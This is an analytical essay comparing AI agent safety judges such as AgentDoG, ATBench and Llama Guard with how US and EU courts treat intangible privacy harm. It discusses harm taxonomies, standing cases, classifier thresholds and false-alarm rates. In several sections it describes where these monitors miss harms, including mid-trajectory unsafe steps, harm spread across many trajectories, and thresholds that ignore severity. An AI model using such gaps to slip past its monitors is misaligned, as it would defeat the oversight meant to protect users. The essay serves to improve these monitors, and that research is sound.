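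A judge may also use the label "unconfirmed action" loosely. Li and colleagues describe a trajectory in which the agent's failure was choosing a malicious tool. All four models they compared classified the trajectory as unsafe, but none labeled the failure correctly, instead using broader categories such as unconfirmed action. That label may therefore mean only that the judge detected a problem.

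### Privacy beside the harms it causes

The Shanghai list includes privacy harm alongside financial, physical and psychological harm, whereas Citron and Solove treat a privacy violation as a cause of such harms. The list's definition of privacy harm supports their view, since it refers to unauthorized exposure, disclosure and misuse of information. These are activities like those Solove catalogued in 2006, and the definition doesn't specify how they affect the person.

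The laboratory designed its three questions to keep causes and consequences apart, but they don't do so for leaks. "Unauthorized Information Disclosure" is one of the fourteen failure modes, so the same leak can be classified both as the way the agent failed and as the harm that resulted. *AgentDoG* similarly describes unauthorized access as a harm in its introduction and as a form of agent behaviour a page later.

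Suppose an optician's agent emails a bus driver's eye-test results to his depot by mistake. The depot takes him off the road for a week without pay, his colleagues joke about it, he feels humiliated, and he never goes back to the optician. Under the legal lists, this is one disclosure that caused economic, reputational, psychological and relationship harm. Under the Shanghai lists, a judge would probably label the failure as unauthorized disclosure and the harm as privacy, so both labels would describe the leak and leave out the driver's losses.

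ATBench's labellers must choose one harm for each trajectory. Li and colleagues tell them to pick the principal consequence, the one most central to the chain of events. This rule does not settle the driver's case, because the leak is the event closest to the agent's action, but the driver would probably mention the lost week's pay first.

The choice can change the statistics substantially. Imagine 100 leaks that all cause distress, 20 of which also cost somebody money. Labellers who choose privacy whenever information leaks will record only privacy harms, 100 in total. Labellers who look for the effect on the person might record 80 psychological harms and 20 financial ones. A judge that follows the second approach would score 0% against labels from the first, even though it described every case correctly. Privacy labels that replace psychological ones in this way may be one reason why models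 so rarely agree with the official labels on psychological harm.

A real report of harm can also fit more than one label. Researchers who surveyed 151 people about their privacy assigned 445 top-level harm labels to 369 reports. If they had allowed only one label per report, they would have lost at least 76 labels, or about one in six.

Li and colleagues limit each trajectory to one harm to make results easier to compare across categories. They acknowledge that the rule may miss valid alternatives when a case has several causes. The limit isn't technically necessary. Llama Guard, an older safety classifier from Meta, is prompted to list every category a conversation violates. An agent judge could likewise list every harm and record "privacy" under how the agent failed. Anthropic's five dimensions already leave privacy out, which is consistent with treating it as a cause.

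### What the legal typology leaves out

Citron and Solove's typology also has gaps. It starts from violations of people's privacy, so it has little room for damage to machines. For example, an agent might open a school's server to outside connections because an installation kept failing. The Shanghai list counts the weakened server itself as a security harm. The legal typology treats weak security of personal data as an economic harm, so it fits poorly if the server holds only timetables.

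Harm to organizations is another gap. The Shanghai definitions of privacy and reputational harm both mention organizations, so a leaked product design or a false accusation against a charity would count. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists organizations, communities and societies among those that AI can harm. Its taxonomy draws on more than 1,500 documented incidents and issues and has nine main categories and 69 subcategories.

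Harm to public services can be hard for any individual to see. An agent might reserve every free slot at a driving-test centre so that its user can decide later, then cancel all but one the night before. Other learners wait longer and may never know why, but none has lost any privacy. The Shanghai list has a heading for depleting public resources, which the legal typology lacks. The new heading for compliance and auditability fills a similar gap, since an agent that destroys an approval record may make later mistakes harder to trace without injuring anyone in particular.

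Environmental damage is missing from the legal typology, and the Shanghai list covers it only by mentioning the physical environment in its definition of physical harm. Abercrombie and colleagues give it more weight, citing data centres that use up local energy and water. A judge reading one trajectory could notice an agent ordering the wrong pesticide for a field beside a stream. The judge would have much more trouble noticing the combined electricity use of a million ordinary tasks, because each trajectory contains only one of them.

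## How courts screen out intangible harm

A safety judge that reads one trajectory at a time has trouble with harm spread over many people. US federal courts do too, partly by design. To sue, a plaintiff needs standing, which Justice Antonin Scalia summed up as the question "What's it to you?" Her injury must be concrete, particular to her, and either actual or imminent. She must also show that the defendant probably caused it and that a court order would probably remedy it.

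A plaintiff with standing may have to prove harm again later, because most legal claims include harm as an element. At one stage or the other, courts reject claims of intangible harm because the harm may never happen, has no close match in legal history, or cost the plaintiff no money.

### Harm that may never happen

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and activists challenged a law that widened the US government's power to monitor communications. Their work involved talking to foreigners whom the government was likely to find suspicious, so they expected it to listen in. Some travelled abroad to meet clients because they did not trust the phone. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they could not show that surveillance was happening or was "certainly impending". It did not count the cost of their precautions as an injury either.

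The plaintiffs could not get the proof because the programme was secret. Solove and Citron (2016) note in *Risk and Anxiety*, an earlier paper on data breaches, that the public learned of the surveillance only months later, through Edward Snowden. The rule was therefore hardest to satisfy for the people with the least access to the evidence. In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court accepted that a "substantial risk" of harm is sometimes enough, but it did not explain how large that risk must be.

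Lower courts disagree about what to infer from a theft of data. In *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011), the Third Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, rejected claims over a hack of a payroll company because nobody had yet misused the data. In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015), the Seventh Circuit accepted claims from a store's customers who had not yet suffered fraud, and asked why hackers would steal such data if not to misuse it. These customers had a stronger case because thieves had already used other customers' cards, but the courts also differed over whether they could assume that hackers intended to misuse the data.

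### Harm without a close match in history

Spokeo, a website that sells background information, published a profile describing a man named Robins as a wealthy, married professional with children. He said none of this was true and that it hurt his job search because employers might think him overqualified or unwilling to move. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile such reports to take reasonable steps to keep them accurate and lets people sue over violations.

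In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a person suing over a violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act must show a "concrete" harm, not just the violation. An intangible harm can qualify if it has a "close relationship" to one that English or American courts have traditionally accepted as grounds for a lawsuit. Judges should also consider Congress's view of whether the harm qualifies. The Court doubted that publishing a wrong zip code could by itself harm anybody. It sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which found the harm to Robins concrete.

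Appeals courts then reached opposite results on similar facts. The Third Circuit accepted job applicants' lost chance to respond to their background checks as a harm in itself, even though the checks were accurate. The Ninth Circuit considered whether the outcome would have been different. It rejected the claim of an applicant who had not seen his credit report in time, because correct information in the report would have disqualified him anyway.

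The next major case was a class action, a lawsuit that a few named people bring on behalf of many. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, sold an add-on that checked people's names against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The add-on compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because his name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought the car in her own name.

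Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with inaccurate alerts in their files. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that 1,853 of them, including Ramirez, had standing to sue over the alerts because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses, a harm that closely resembled defamation. The other 6,332, or 77% of the class, had no standing. Justice Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer.

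The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion could have sent out the alerts at any time. The majority compared them to a woman driving home ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue for damages if he hits her car, but not if she gets home safely. The majority applied this reasoning only to claims for money. A person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can still ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. A safety judge that can block an action is more like a court granting an injunction than one awarding damages.

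The Court left open whether distress about a known risk could count as harm. The 6,332 class members could not rely on distress because they had not shown that they knew about the alerts.

The 6,332 figure also depends partly on what the lawyers proved. Both sides had agreed on which reports TransUnion sent out during a seven-month period, but the plaintiffs claimed damages for 46 months. Everyone in the class had asked for a copy of their file, which people usually do before a transaction that involves a credit check. The plaintiffs argued that businesses had therefore probably received many of the other reports during the remaining months. The majority called this a serious argument but found the inference too weak, since the lawyers could have asked the class members. Some of the 6,332 may well have suffered the same harm as Ramirez without any record of it.

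Justice Thomas, usually one of the Court's conservatives, wrote a dissent that the three liberal justices joined. He argued that when the United States was founded, a person could sue over a violation of his private rights, such as a trespass on his land, without showing any damage. If he is right, the majority's historical test leaves out this part of the history.

### Where standing law is in 2026

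Federal courts had cited *TransUnion v. Ramirez* more than 5,000 times by June 2026, according to Caldwell and Batalden's *Revisiting TransUnion's Underused Standing Rule, 5 Years On* (2026). The courts still disagree about how closely an injury must resemble older, recognized harms. Hua (2026) points out that data privacy statutes often create new kinds of injury, which are the hardest to match to older ones.

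In October 2025, the Fourth Circuit decided *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance*, a case about hackers who gained access to nearly three million driver's licence numbers. The court held that two of the named plaintiffs, who had found their numbers on the dark web, had standing to sue, but the other two did not. *Standing in the Dark* (Inside Class Actions, 2025) explains that the court compared the first two plaintiffs' harm to public disclosure of private facts, one of Prosser's four privacy torts. It was enough that information they would justifiably prefer to control had become accessible to many people. Lawfare reports that the court broke with other appeals courts by accepting information that is not "embarrassing or salacious".

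A critique in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that the Fourth Circuit misapplied *TransUnion* and created three conflicts with other appeals courts. The Supreme Court might have resolved those conflicts, but the parties settled and the Court dismissed the request for review, so the ruling stands (Mealey's, *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision*, 2026).

Other recent plaintiffs have had less success. In April 2026, a federal judge in Georgia dismissed *Hall v. Bitcoin Depot*, a claim by a user of cryptocurrency cash machines after their operator suffered a data breach. *Georgia Federal Court Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue* (Maatman, Bjork and Garippo, 2026) reports that the claim failed because he had not described any specific misuse of his data.

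A federal judge in Maryland, which is in the Fourth Circuit, dismissed a similar case against the health technology company Healthcare Interactive. Six of the 17 named plaintiffs described specific harms, but none gave enough detail to connect those harms to the breach or to information the company held, Mealey's reported in *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability* (2026). Even where a court accepts a kind of harm, plaintiffs can fail because they cannot trace it to the defendant, which is harder when their data has been exposed in several breaches.

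These limits apply only to federal courts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), an advocacy group, notes that state courts can still hear cases without a concrete harm, and that Thomas thought the decision might be a "pyrrhic victory" for companies. But plaintiffs must show harm to win most claims in state courts.

### Harm that cost no money

In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must prove some "actual damages" to receive even the minimum payment that the federal Privacy Act sets for violations. The US Department of Labor had improperly disclosed the Social Security numbers of people claiming benefits for black lung disease, and the lead plaintiff said the disclosure had torn him "all to pieces".

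*Doe v. Chao* left open what counts as actual damages under the Privacy Act. In *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper* (2012), a pilot sued for humiliation and distress after federal agencies shared records revealing that he had HIV. The Court limited actual damages under the act to financial loss. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the act partly to prevent embarrassment. After these two decisions, a person who suffers severe distress but no financial loss cannot get even the act's minimum payment.

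*Senne v. Village of Palatine* (2015) went further, because the statute contained no harm requirement. The Illinois village printed drivers' personal details, such as height and weight, on parking tickets and left them under windscreen wipers. Senne sued under the Driver's Privacy Protection Act. The Seventh Circuit weighed the usefulness of printing the details against the danger, and found no evidence that they had led to stalking, identity theft or any other crime or tort. The court admitted that the act does not mention such a balance. The court may have been right that the tickets did little damage, but Congress had not asked judges to assess harm case by case.

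Contract claims tend to fail for a similar reason. Courts are reluctant to treat a company's privacy policy as a contract, and even when they do, they usually require a financial loss. Yet in cases that fit one of the four privacy torts, courts usually presume harm, even if the only harm is distress. Citron and Solove conclude that the law has no consistent theory of privacy harm. The difference between the contract and tort cases suggests that judges can assess distress when they want to, and that whether they do depends largely on the legal form of the claim.

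The brother in the headstone case would have trouble proving actual damages under a rule like the one in *Cooper*, because he was disappointed but lost no money.

The screens also change what plaintiffs complain about. In one case, iPhone users alleged that Apple had broken its promise to protect their data from apps, and the court found sufficient harm in the battery power and storage space the apps had used. In *Mey v. Got Warranty* (2016), a court counted the cost of the electricity needed to recharge a phone after unwanted sales calls. Citron and Solove call such findings a legal fiction, because nobody sues over a few cents of electricity. These claims survived, but the court records describe an injury that hardly mattered to the plaintiffs, and a person with a serious intangible injury but no material loss might have lost.

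### Three reasons privacy harms are hard to count

Citron and Solove trace much of the courts' trouble with privacy harms to the harms themselves, many of which are small but numerous. One unwanted email is a minor nuisance, but hundreds from different companies take up a good part of somebody's day. A single company can also do a little harm to millions of people. If a company makes a million sales calls that each waste two minutes, people lose about 33,000 hours, or some 17 years of full-time work, but no individual loses enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

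The harm also often depends on what somebody does with the data later. Suppose a company improperly shares a customer's data with another company. The recipient may never use it, or may combine it with other records years later, after the legal deadline for suing has passed. The court doesn't know which harm might occur, let alone how likely it is. The reckless driver example in *TransUnion* is a poor comparison, because the woman in it knows within minutes whether she got home safely, while a person whose data has leaked may not know for years whether she is out of danger.

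Some privacy harm also falls on society. Citron and Solove cite scholars who argue that privacy supports democracy, creativity and the ordinary rules of civility. When surveillance chills speech, for example, public debate suffers even for people who never felt watched. A court that considers only the harm to each plaintiff does not count that loss.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can handle the first difficulty better than most courts. It may act against a business practice as "unfair" if three conditions hold:

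- the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it

Under the commission's policy statement, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people", so the two wasted minutes could count. The commission can also act on some risks before they materialize, because the test includes the word "likely". However, the policy usually excludes emotional harm, so the test relaxes the size requirement more than the preference for tangible injuries.

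Regulators also have few staff relative to the number of violations. In one year, the Federal Communications Commission, which enforces the law on unwanted sales calls, received 47,704 complaints and issued 23 citations. Many complaints may have had no merit, but the gap helps explain why Congress let people sue callers directly.

### Reasons for the courts' caution

The majority in *TransUnion* relies mainly on the separation of powers. The Constitution limits federal judges to "cases" and "controversies", which the majority reads as requiring an injury. It also holds that the executive branch should choose which lawbreakers to pursue, because its leaders answer to voters and private plaintiffs and their lawyers do not. Without an injury requirement, the majority argues, Congress could let every American collect $100 from any business that broke a pollution law anywhere in the country, so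 a resident of Hawaii could sue over a factory that had polluted land in Maine.

The constitutional argument for limiting standing concerns who should enforce the law. It does not show that the people denied standing were unharmed, although the majority's language sometimes suggests this. Someone could accept the argument and still believe that a false terrorist alert in a person's file leaves that person worse off. Safety judges do not divide power between branches of government, so the argument gives them little reason to be cautious about recognizing intangible harm.

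The courts' practical reasons are more widely relevant. Once a court accepts that some intangible harms count, it has to decide which, and the cases give little guidance. The Sixth Circuit remarked in 2018 that five smart lawyers in a room would soon appreciate how hard it is to find the line between harms that count and harms that don't. Physical injury and lost money at least give judges a test they can apply consistently.

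Claims of intangible harm are also hard to check, since anybody can say that a leak upset them. If the 6,332 in *TransUnion* had won, many would first have learned of their supposed injury when a cheque arrived. Statutory payments attract opportunists too. Melody Stoops bought 35 mobile phones in order to receive illegal sales calls and sue the callers. A court dismissed her case in 2016 because calls she had hoped for did not invade her privacy. Citron and Solove reply that she was still harmed, and that somebody has to catch the callers. The need to catch callers is persuasive, but the claim that she was harmed is much less so, because Feinberg defines harm as a setback to interests and it is hard to say which of hers the calls set back.

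Finally, small losses can add up to ruinous liability. The Video Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed after a newspaper published a story based on a Supreme Court nominee's video rentals, sets damages of $2,500 per violation (Today's General Counsel, *Supreme Court to Hear Case Involving Video Privacy Protection Act*, 2026). A website that improperly shared the viewing records of a million people could owe $2.5 billion, even if none of them noticed. In January 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide who counts as a "consumer" under the act. According to Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take On Definition of Consumer Under VPPA*, the dispute is over whether an online newsletter subscriber qualifies.

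Citron and Solove accept much of this concern, and describe some class actions as little more than shakedowns in which companies pay the lawyers to go away. They also think some judges deny harm because those judges do not want to bankrupt a company to give each person a few cents. If so, the judges have a good reason to limit damages but present it as a finding that nobody was harmed.

### When a plaintiff should have to prove harm

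Along with the typology of seven harms, *Privacy Harms* proposes that many cases should not require proof of harm at all. Citron and Solove think courts should first ask what a lawsuit is for, and they distinguish three aims.

| Aim | What the court is trying to do | Suitable remedy | Should the plaintiff have to prove harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Make up for somebody's loss | Damages equal to the loss | Yes |
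| Deterrence | Discourage this defendant and others from breaking the law | A sum large enough to discourage them | No |
| Equity | Put things right where money would not | An order to stop, to correct a record or to keep a promise | No |

A court must know the size of a loss to compensate it, so requiring proof of harm makes sense when the goal is compensation. When the goal is deterrence, one plaintiff's loss may be a poor guide to how much a company should pay. Paying a few cents each to a billion people doesn't help them, but it may bankrupt the company and discourage others from offering useful services. In other cases, total losses may be too small to deter the company. Citron and Solove argue that courts are using the wrong tool when they rely on compensation for every purpose.

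They would apply this idea to contracts by having courts enforce the promises in privacy policies and award plaintiffs legal fees and a modest sum for their trouble. They also argue that courts should not require proof of harm when a statute lets people sue without it. The Illinois Supreme Court took this approach in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a case under the state's law on biometric data such as fingerprints. It held that plaintiffs did not have to show harm because the legislature meant the right to sue to help prevent violations.

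TransUnion's history supports the case for deterrence. Sandra Cortez sued the company in 2005 after it matched her with a listed person who had a similar name but was 27 years younger. The jury awarded her $50,000 for her losses and $750,000 as punishment, and urged the company in a handwritten note to overhaul its practices. A judge cut the punishment to $100,000. TransUnion began to require an exact match of names and to call people a "potential match", but it still didn't compare birth dates. Compensating Cortez did not prevent the same kind of error from affecting thousands of other people.

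The 6,332 undisclosed files are good evidence for the purpose of deterrence because they show how often the company's procedure went wrong. The Court's ruling reduced the damages the company faced. The lower court had approved about $40 million for the whole class, or $4,921 per member. At the same rate, the 1,853 people with standing would receive about $9.1 million.

Citron and Solove also describe the Fair Credit Reporting Act as a bargain. Congress restricted people's right to sue credit agencies for defamation and invasion of privacy under state law, and gave them a federal right to sue in exchange. By requiring plaintiffs to show concrete harm, the Supreme Court has taken away part of the federal right without lifting the restrictions on state claims.

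Under the proposal, damages meant to deter would no longer depend on harm, so courts would need another way to set the amount, but the article gives no formula. Harm also affects how much deterrence is worthwhile, since a society should spend more to prevent stalking than to prevent wrong zip codes. So even if plaintiffs need not prove harm, someone must still assess how harmful the practice generally is. Citron and Solove partly allow for this by leaving the judgement to legislatures. They also suggest that legislatures could let courts require harm where a regulator has already enforced the law effectively, because compensation would then be the only remaining aim. They acknowledge that their approach would require a substantial change in American law.

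### The European approach

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separates fines from compensation. Regulators can fine violations without proof that any individual suffered damage. Article 82 gives compensation to anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" because of a violation, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that this compensation is not meant to punish.

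The leading case on Article 82 is *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal service had used statistics to predict people's political preferences, and one man, upset to learn that it had linked him to a particular party, claimed €1,000. The service had not shared the prediction with anyone, so he was in much the same position as the 6,332 people in *TransUnion*. The Court of Justice held that a violation alone does not entitle a person to money. The person must prove that the violation caused damage, but national courts may not reject a claim because the damage is not serious enough.

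The Court of Justice has since applied these rules to the fear that personal data will be misused. In December 2023, after hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, it held that such fear can itself be damage if a national court finds it well founded. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), shop staff gave a customer's purchase and credit documents to a stranger by mistake and got them back within about half an hour. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk does not justify compensation, for example where the stranger never looked at the documents.

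The Court of Justice of the European Union also held in *Agentsia po vpisvaniyata* (October 2024) that even a temporary loss of control over personal data can be enough for compensation, without further tangible consequences, if the person proves that she actually suffered damage, however slight. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then treated loss of control as damage in itself in a November 2024 case about data copied from Facebook profiles, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. A million such awards would cost a company €100 million, so low awards reduce the problem of mass liability but don't remove it.

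In *Quirin Privatbank* (September 2025), a bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person, who knew the applicant. An AI agent with access to a company's messages could easily make the same mistake. The Court of Justice held that feelings such as worry or annoyance can be compensated if the applicant proves that he had them and that the violation caused them. American courts first ask whether a kind of harm resembles one they have long recognized. The European rules allow claims for most kinds of harm but depend more on whether each claimant can prove what they felt.

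European law is stricter about emotional harm when the claim concerns a defective product. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates psychological injury only if the injury is medically recognized. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. Under its preamble, a privacy violation or discrimination does not by itself create liability. If a defective assistant sent a patient's psychiatric records to her neighbours and she developed a diagnosed depression, she might have a claim under the directive. If she were only humiliated, she would have to rely on the GDPR or national law.

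## Where classifiers screen out the same harms

Developers of safety judges make technical choices that can keep intangible harm out of the results, usually without intending to. Five of these choices resemble the reasons American courts reject claims of intangible harm. In some cases the technical choice and the legal reason have a common cause, so a remedy from one field might help in the other, while in the rest only the effects are similar.

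| Legal screen | Matching choice | Where it acts | Do they share a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm must be concrete | Labelling a case unsafe only on observable evidence | Training data and test labels | Yes: intangible harm leaves little evidence |
| The harm must resemble one from legal history | Relying on resemblance to training examples | Training | No: courts chose their test, while models pick theirs up from data |
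| The harm must be imminent | Flagging only above a set probability | Verdict | Partly: the future is uncertain for both, but a judge often acts before any harm occurs |
| The plaintiff herself must be injured | Judging one action or trajectory at a time | Input | Yes: the harm can be larger than the unit under review |
| Judges fear ruinous liability | Limiting false alarms | Threshold and harm list | No: courts fear paying for real harms, developers fear interrupting harmless actions |

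### Observable evidence

The Shanghai laboratory applies an evidence rule at two points, the first of which is the training data. After the software writes a trajectory meant to be unsafe, a filter looks for visible signs that things went wrong once the risk appeared. *AgentDoG* lists the signs: the agent strayed from its goal, trusted tainted information, misused a tool, and caused the intended harm or left "an explicitly traceable harm path". The filter also checks that the outcome matches the harm category the software had drawn. The quality checks together discard about 48% of all trajectories, but often for faults such as broken formatting, so the figure doesn't show how many lacked visible harm.

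The second point is the test set, where human reviewers check that an "unsafe" verdict rests on "observable evidence rather than mere intent" when the four labelling models disagree about a case. This precaution is reasonable because a reviewer could otherwise judge an agent unsafe for a plan it never carried out.

In one respect the laboratory's rule is easier to satisfy than the Supreme Court's. The laboratory requires only a traceable path to harm, whereas most of the people with false terrorist alerts in *TransUnion* lost because nobody had sent their reports out. The headstone order would probably satisfy the evidence rule, since the brother's note about Sunday and the order on Thursday are both in the record. It would fail the other check because the outcome matches no category on the harm list.

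The evidence rule is more likely to screen out harms that happen in people's minds or after the record ends. A chilling effect like the one on Grindr's users, for example, leaves no trace in the record. A psychological harm can pass the filter if the agent writes a threat or an insult, so the training data probably contains more threats than subtle humiliations.

Courts and developers both need some way to check a claim. A court can hear the plaintiff describe her distress, but a log usually contains no testimony from the people affected, so the same demand for evidence excludes more harms when a safety judge applies it.

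Incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, classify intangible and potential harms instead of rejecting them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. The framework requires tangible harm to involve observable injury, loss or damage, puts intangible harm in a separate class, and distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. The AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

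A safety judge could have a third verdict for the same purpose. SkillPrivus, the auditing system for agent skills, marks a data move "incomplete" when the evidence is inconclusive or its model fails to judge the move. A court has no such option at the end of a trial, because a plaintiff who hasn't proved her case loses.

### Resemblance to training examples

In *Spokeo*, the Supreme Court asked whether an intangible harm has a close relationship to one that courts have long accepted. A trained classifier also works best on cases that resemble its training examples. Two versions of Llama Guard, which Meta built for conversations, caught 17 and 41 of the 250 unsafe trajectories in the first ATBench, and neither raised a false alarm. *AgentDoG* explains that such models often overlook unsafe steps in the middle of a trajectory.

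Training on trajectories can make a classifier much more accurate. Before the Shanghai laboratory trained it, the small model Qwen3-4B caught 52.8% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged about 30% of the safe ones. Afterwards it caught 95.6% and wrongly flagged 10%. Its recall also rose on two benchmarks from other researchers, from 62.4% to 98.0% on R-Judge and from 33.1% to 77.3% on ASSE-Safety. The gain therefore extends to cases the laboratory did not write, though recall on ASSE-Safety remained well below the other two.

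Courts and classifiers both tend to screen out novel harms, but for different reasons. The Supreme Court's majority bases its history test on its reading of the Constitution, so Congress cannot remove the test by statute. Developers did not choose to limit classifiers to familiar harms, and a developer who notices the problem can write new examples and retrain the model. This makes the novelty screen the easiest of the five to change.

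### Probability and the decision to flag

Courts ask whether a future harm is "certainly impending" or at least a substantial risk. Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a cutoff above which the verdict is "unsafe". A single cutoff does not account for how bad the harm would be. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of ordering napkins in the wrong colour and a 1% chance of deleting a family's only copies of its photographs. A cutoff of 50% would flag the napkin order but not the risk of deletion.

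A developer can also lose information about uncertainty before training starts. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people rate requests to a chatbot as completely safe, uncertain but safe, uncertain but harmful, or completely harmful, then merged the four levels into two for training. The model therefore received the same label for a doubtful "safe" as for a confident one, although most disagreements between raters had been between neighbouring levels.

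*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the probabilities and yes-or-no labels from the safety classifier WildGuard predicted people's harm ratings. The researchers asked 100 Americans to rate 150 requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). On average, WildGuard's probabilities were off by 36 points, its yes-or-no labels by 40, and random guesses by 39. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests, which puts yes-or-no labels at a disadvantage because neither 0 nor 100 can be close to a borderline rating, but these are also the requests for which a cutoff matters most.

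A better rule compares the expected harm with the cost of interrupting the agent. If p is the probability of harm, s its severity for each person, n the number of people affected and c the cost of the interruption, the judge should flag an action when

p × s × n > c.

The rule flags the photographs even at 1%, because s is very large and asking the user is little trouble. Unlike a court awarding damages, a judge that reviews planned actions cannot dismiss a harm for not having happened yet, because that is true of every harm it considers.

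### A minute each from 40,000 people

Suppose a city library uses an agent to tidy its membership list. Twelve of the 40,000 records lack a phone number, and the agent drafts an email asking every member to log in and confirm their details, which takes about a minute. If they all comply, they will spend about 667 hours in total, or nearly 17 weeks of full-time work. No member loses enough time to complain about, so a judge that checks the burden on each recipient separately will find no serious burden on any of them.

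Suppose the judge thinks there is an even chance that the librarian would not want to email everyone, and that she would need two minutes to read and answer a question about it. For one member, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 minute × 1 member, or half a minute, which is less than the time needed for the question. For the whole list, it is 0.5 × 1 minute × 40,000 members, or 20,000 minutes. Under the same rule, asking is worthwhile only if the judge counts all the recipients instead of one.

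The harm from interrupting, c, also explains why the judge should not hold up every mass email. A warning to boil the tap water takes 40,000 people a minute each to read as well, but a delay could make some of them ill, so c is much higher.

One objection to the rule is that it treats a minute lost by each of 40,000 people as equal to 667 hours lost by one person, which is worse because she might lose her job over it. This hardly matters in the library's case, because the expected loss is 10,000 times the time it takes to ask, but it could matter in closer cases. The rule also needs a common unit. Minutes work for emails, but somebody has to decide how many minutes to count for losing a say in a family matter.

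Here the judge could at least count the recipients, because the draft lists them. Adding up harm across steps is harder. Under the laboratory's definition, a trajectory is unsafe if at least one step is unsafe. An agent that sends somebody twenty reminders in a day may take no step that is unsafe on its own. A model that reads the whole record could still detect the pattern, but the definition does not require it to add up the harm.

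Harm spread over many trajectories is even harder to detect. If 40,000 agents each send one pointless email, each judge sees only one sender and one recipient. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with incident reports, where a harm may be spread over thousands of people and impossible to observe in any one of them. They record such cases as harm to a group, although these are among the hardest to analyse and compare. They also group incidents with the same cause, similar harms and the same system as "variants". A developer could do something similar by storing low scores and adding them up across users. Without such a system, a safety judge has no equivalent of the class action that courts use.

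### What wider lists cost

Every new check brings its own false alarms. Suppose a developer adds seven checks, one for each of Citron and Solove's harms, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless actions that at least one check flags is

1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.068, or 6.8%.

If their errors are independent, the seven checks would raise about 680 false alarms in 10,000 harmless actions (6.8%), compared with 100 from a single check. The rate would reach its maximum of 7% if the errors never overlapped, and could fall as low as 1% if all seven checks always made the same mistakes.

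The share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare harm is. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are harmful, and a judge has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 10,000 actions, the judge would flag 160 of the 200 harmful ones and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so only about one in four of its flags would be correct. For half to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.6%.

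This effect is hard to see in benchmarks because about half of their cases are unsafe. On the first ATBench, 90.5% of the flags from the 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG were correct. If only 2% of cases were unsafe, about 16% of its flags would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate.

Whether one right flag in four is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the judge only asks the user a question that takes a minute to answer, users spend about 650 minutes on the 650 questions, or about four minutes for each harmful action the judge catches. That is worthwhile if the harms are at all serious. But people who get three needless questions for every useful one may start to approve everything without reading, and the judge would then stop much less harm than its recall would lead us to expect. If a flag blocks the action outright, somebody has to redo the 490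 tasks that the judge blocked by mistake.

The comparison with mass liability is loose. A court that fears bankrupting a company is considering payments to many people who may really have been harmed, while a developer who fears false alarms is considering actions that would have harmed nobody. But Citron and Solove complain that courts deny the existence of a harm because recognizing it would be expensive, and a developer does much the same by deleting a category from the harm list because it raises too many false alarms. If the test labels follow the same list, the safety judge's scores even improve. Keeping the category and raising its threshold would reduce the false alarms while still showing how many real harms the judge misses as a result.

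### Disagreement about intangible harm

Labels come from people or models who must first agree that something is harmful. The best evidence on whether they agree less about intangible harm comes from research on chatbots. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, collected 525 chatbot responses to prompts about disability. Each response went to two of four annotators, who had experience of disabilities such as low vision and limited mobility. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.31. It was lowest for pity (0.09) and for erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters. It was highest for physical harm, such as telling a blind cook to touch a hot pan, and for stereotyping.

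The high agreement on stereotyping shows that annotators do not agree only on tangible harms. A crude stereotype causes no physical or financial injury, but it is easy to spot. The low agreement figures for pity and erasure are uncertain, because those categories had only 33 and 30 responses. The annotators rated the prompts about erasure among the most harmful in the set, so low agreement did not mean that they thought the subject trivial.

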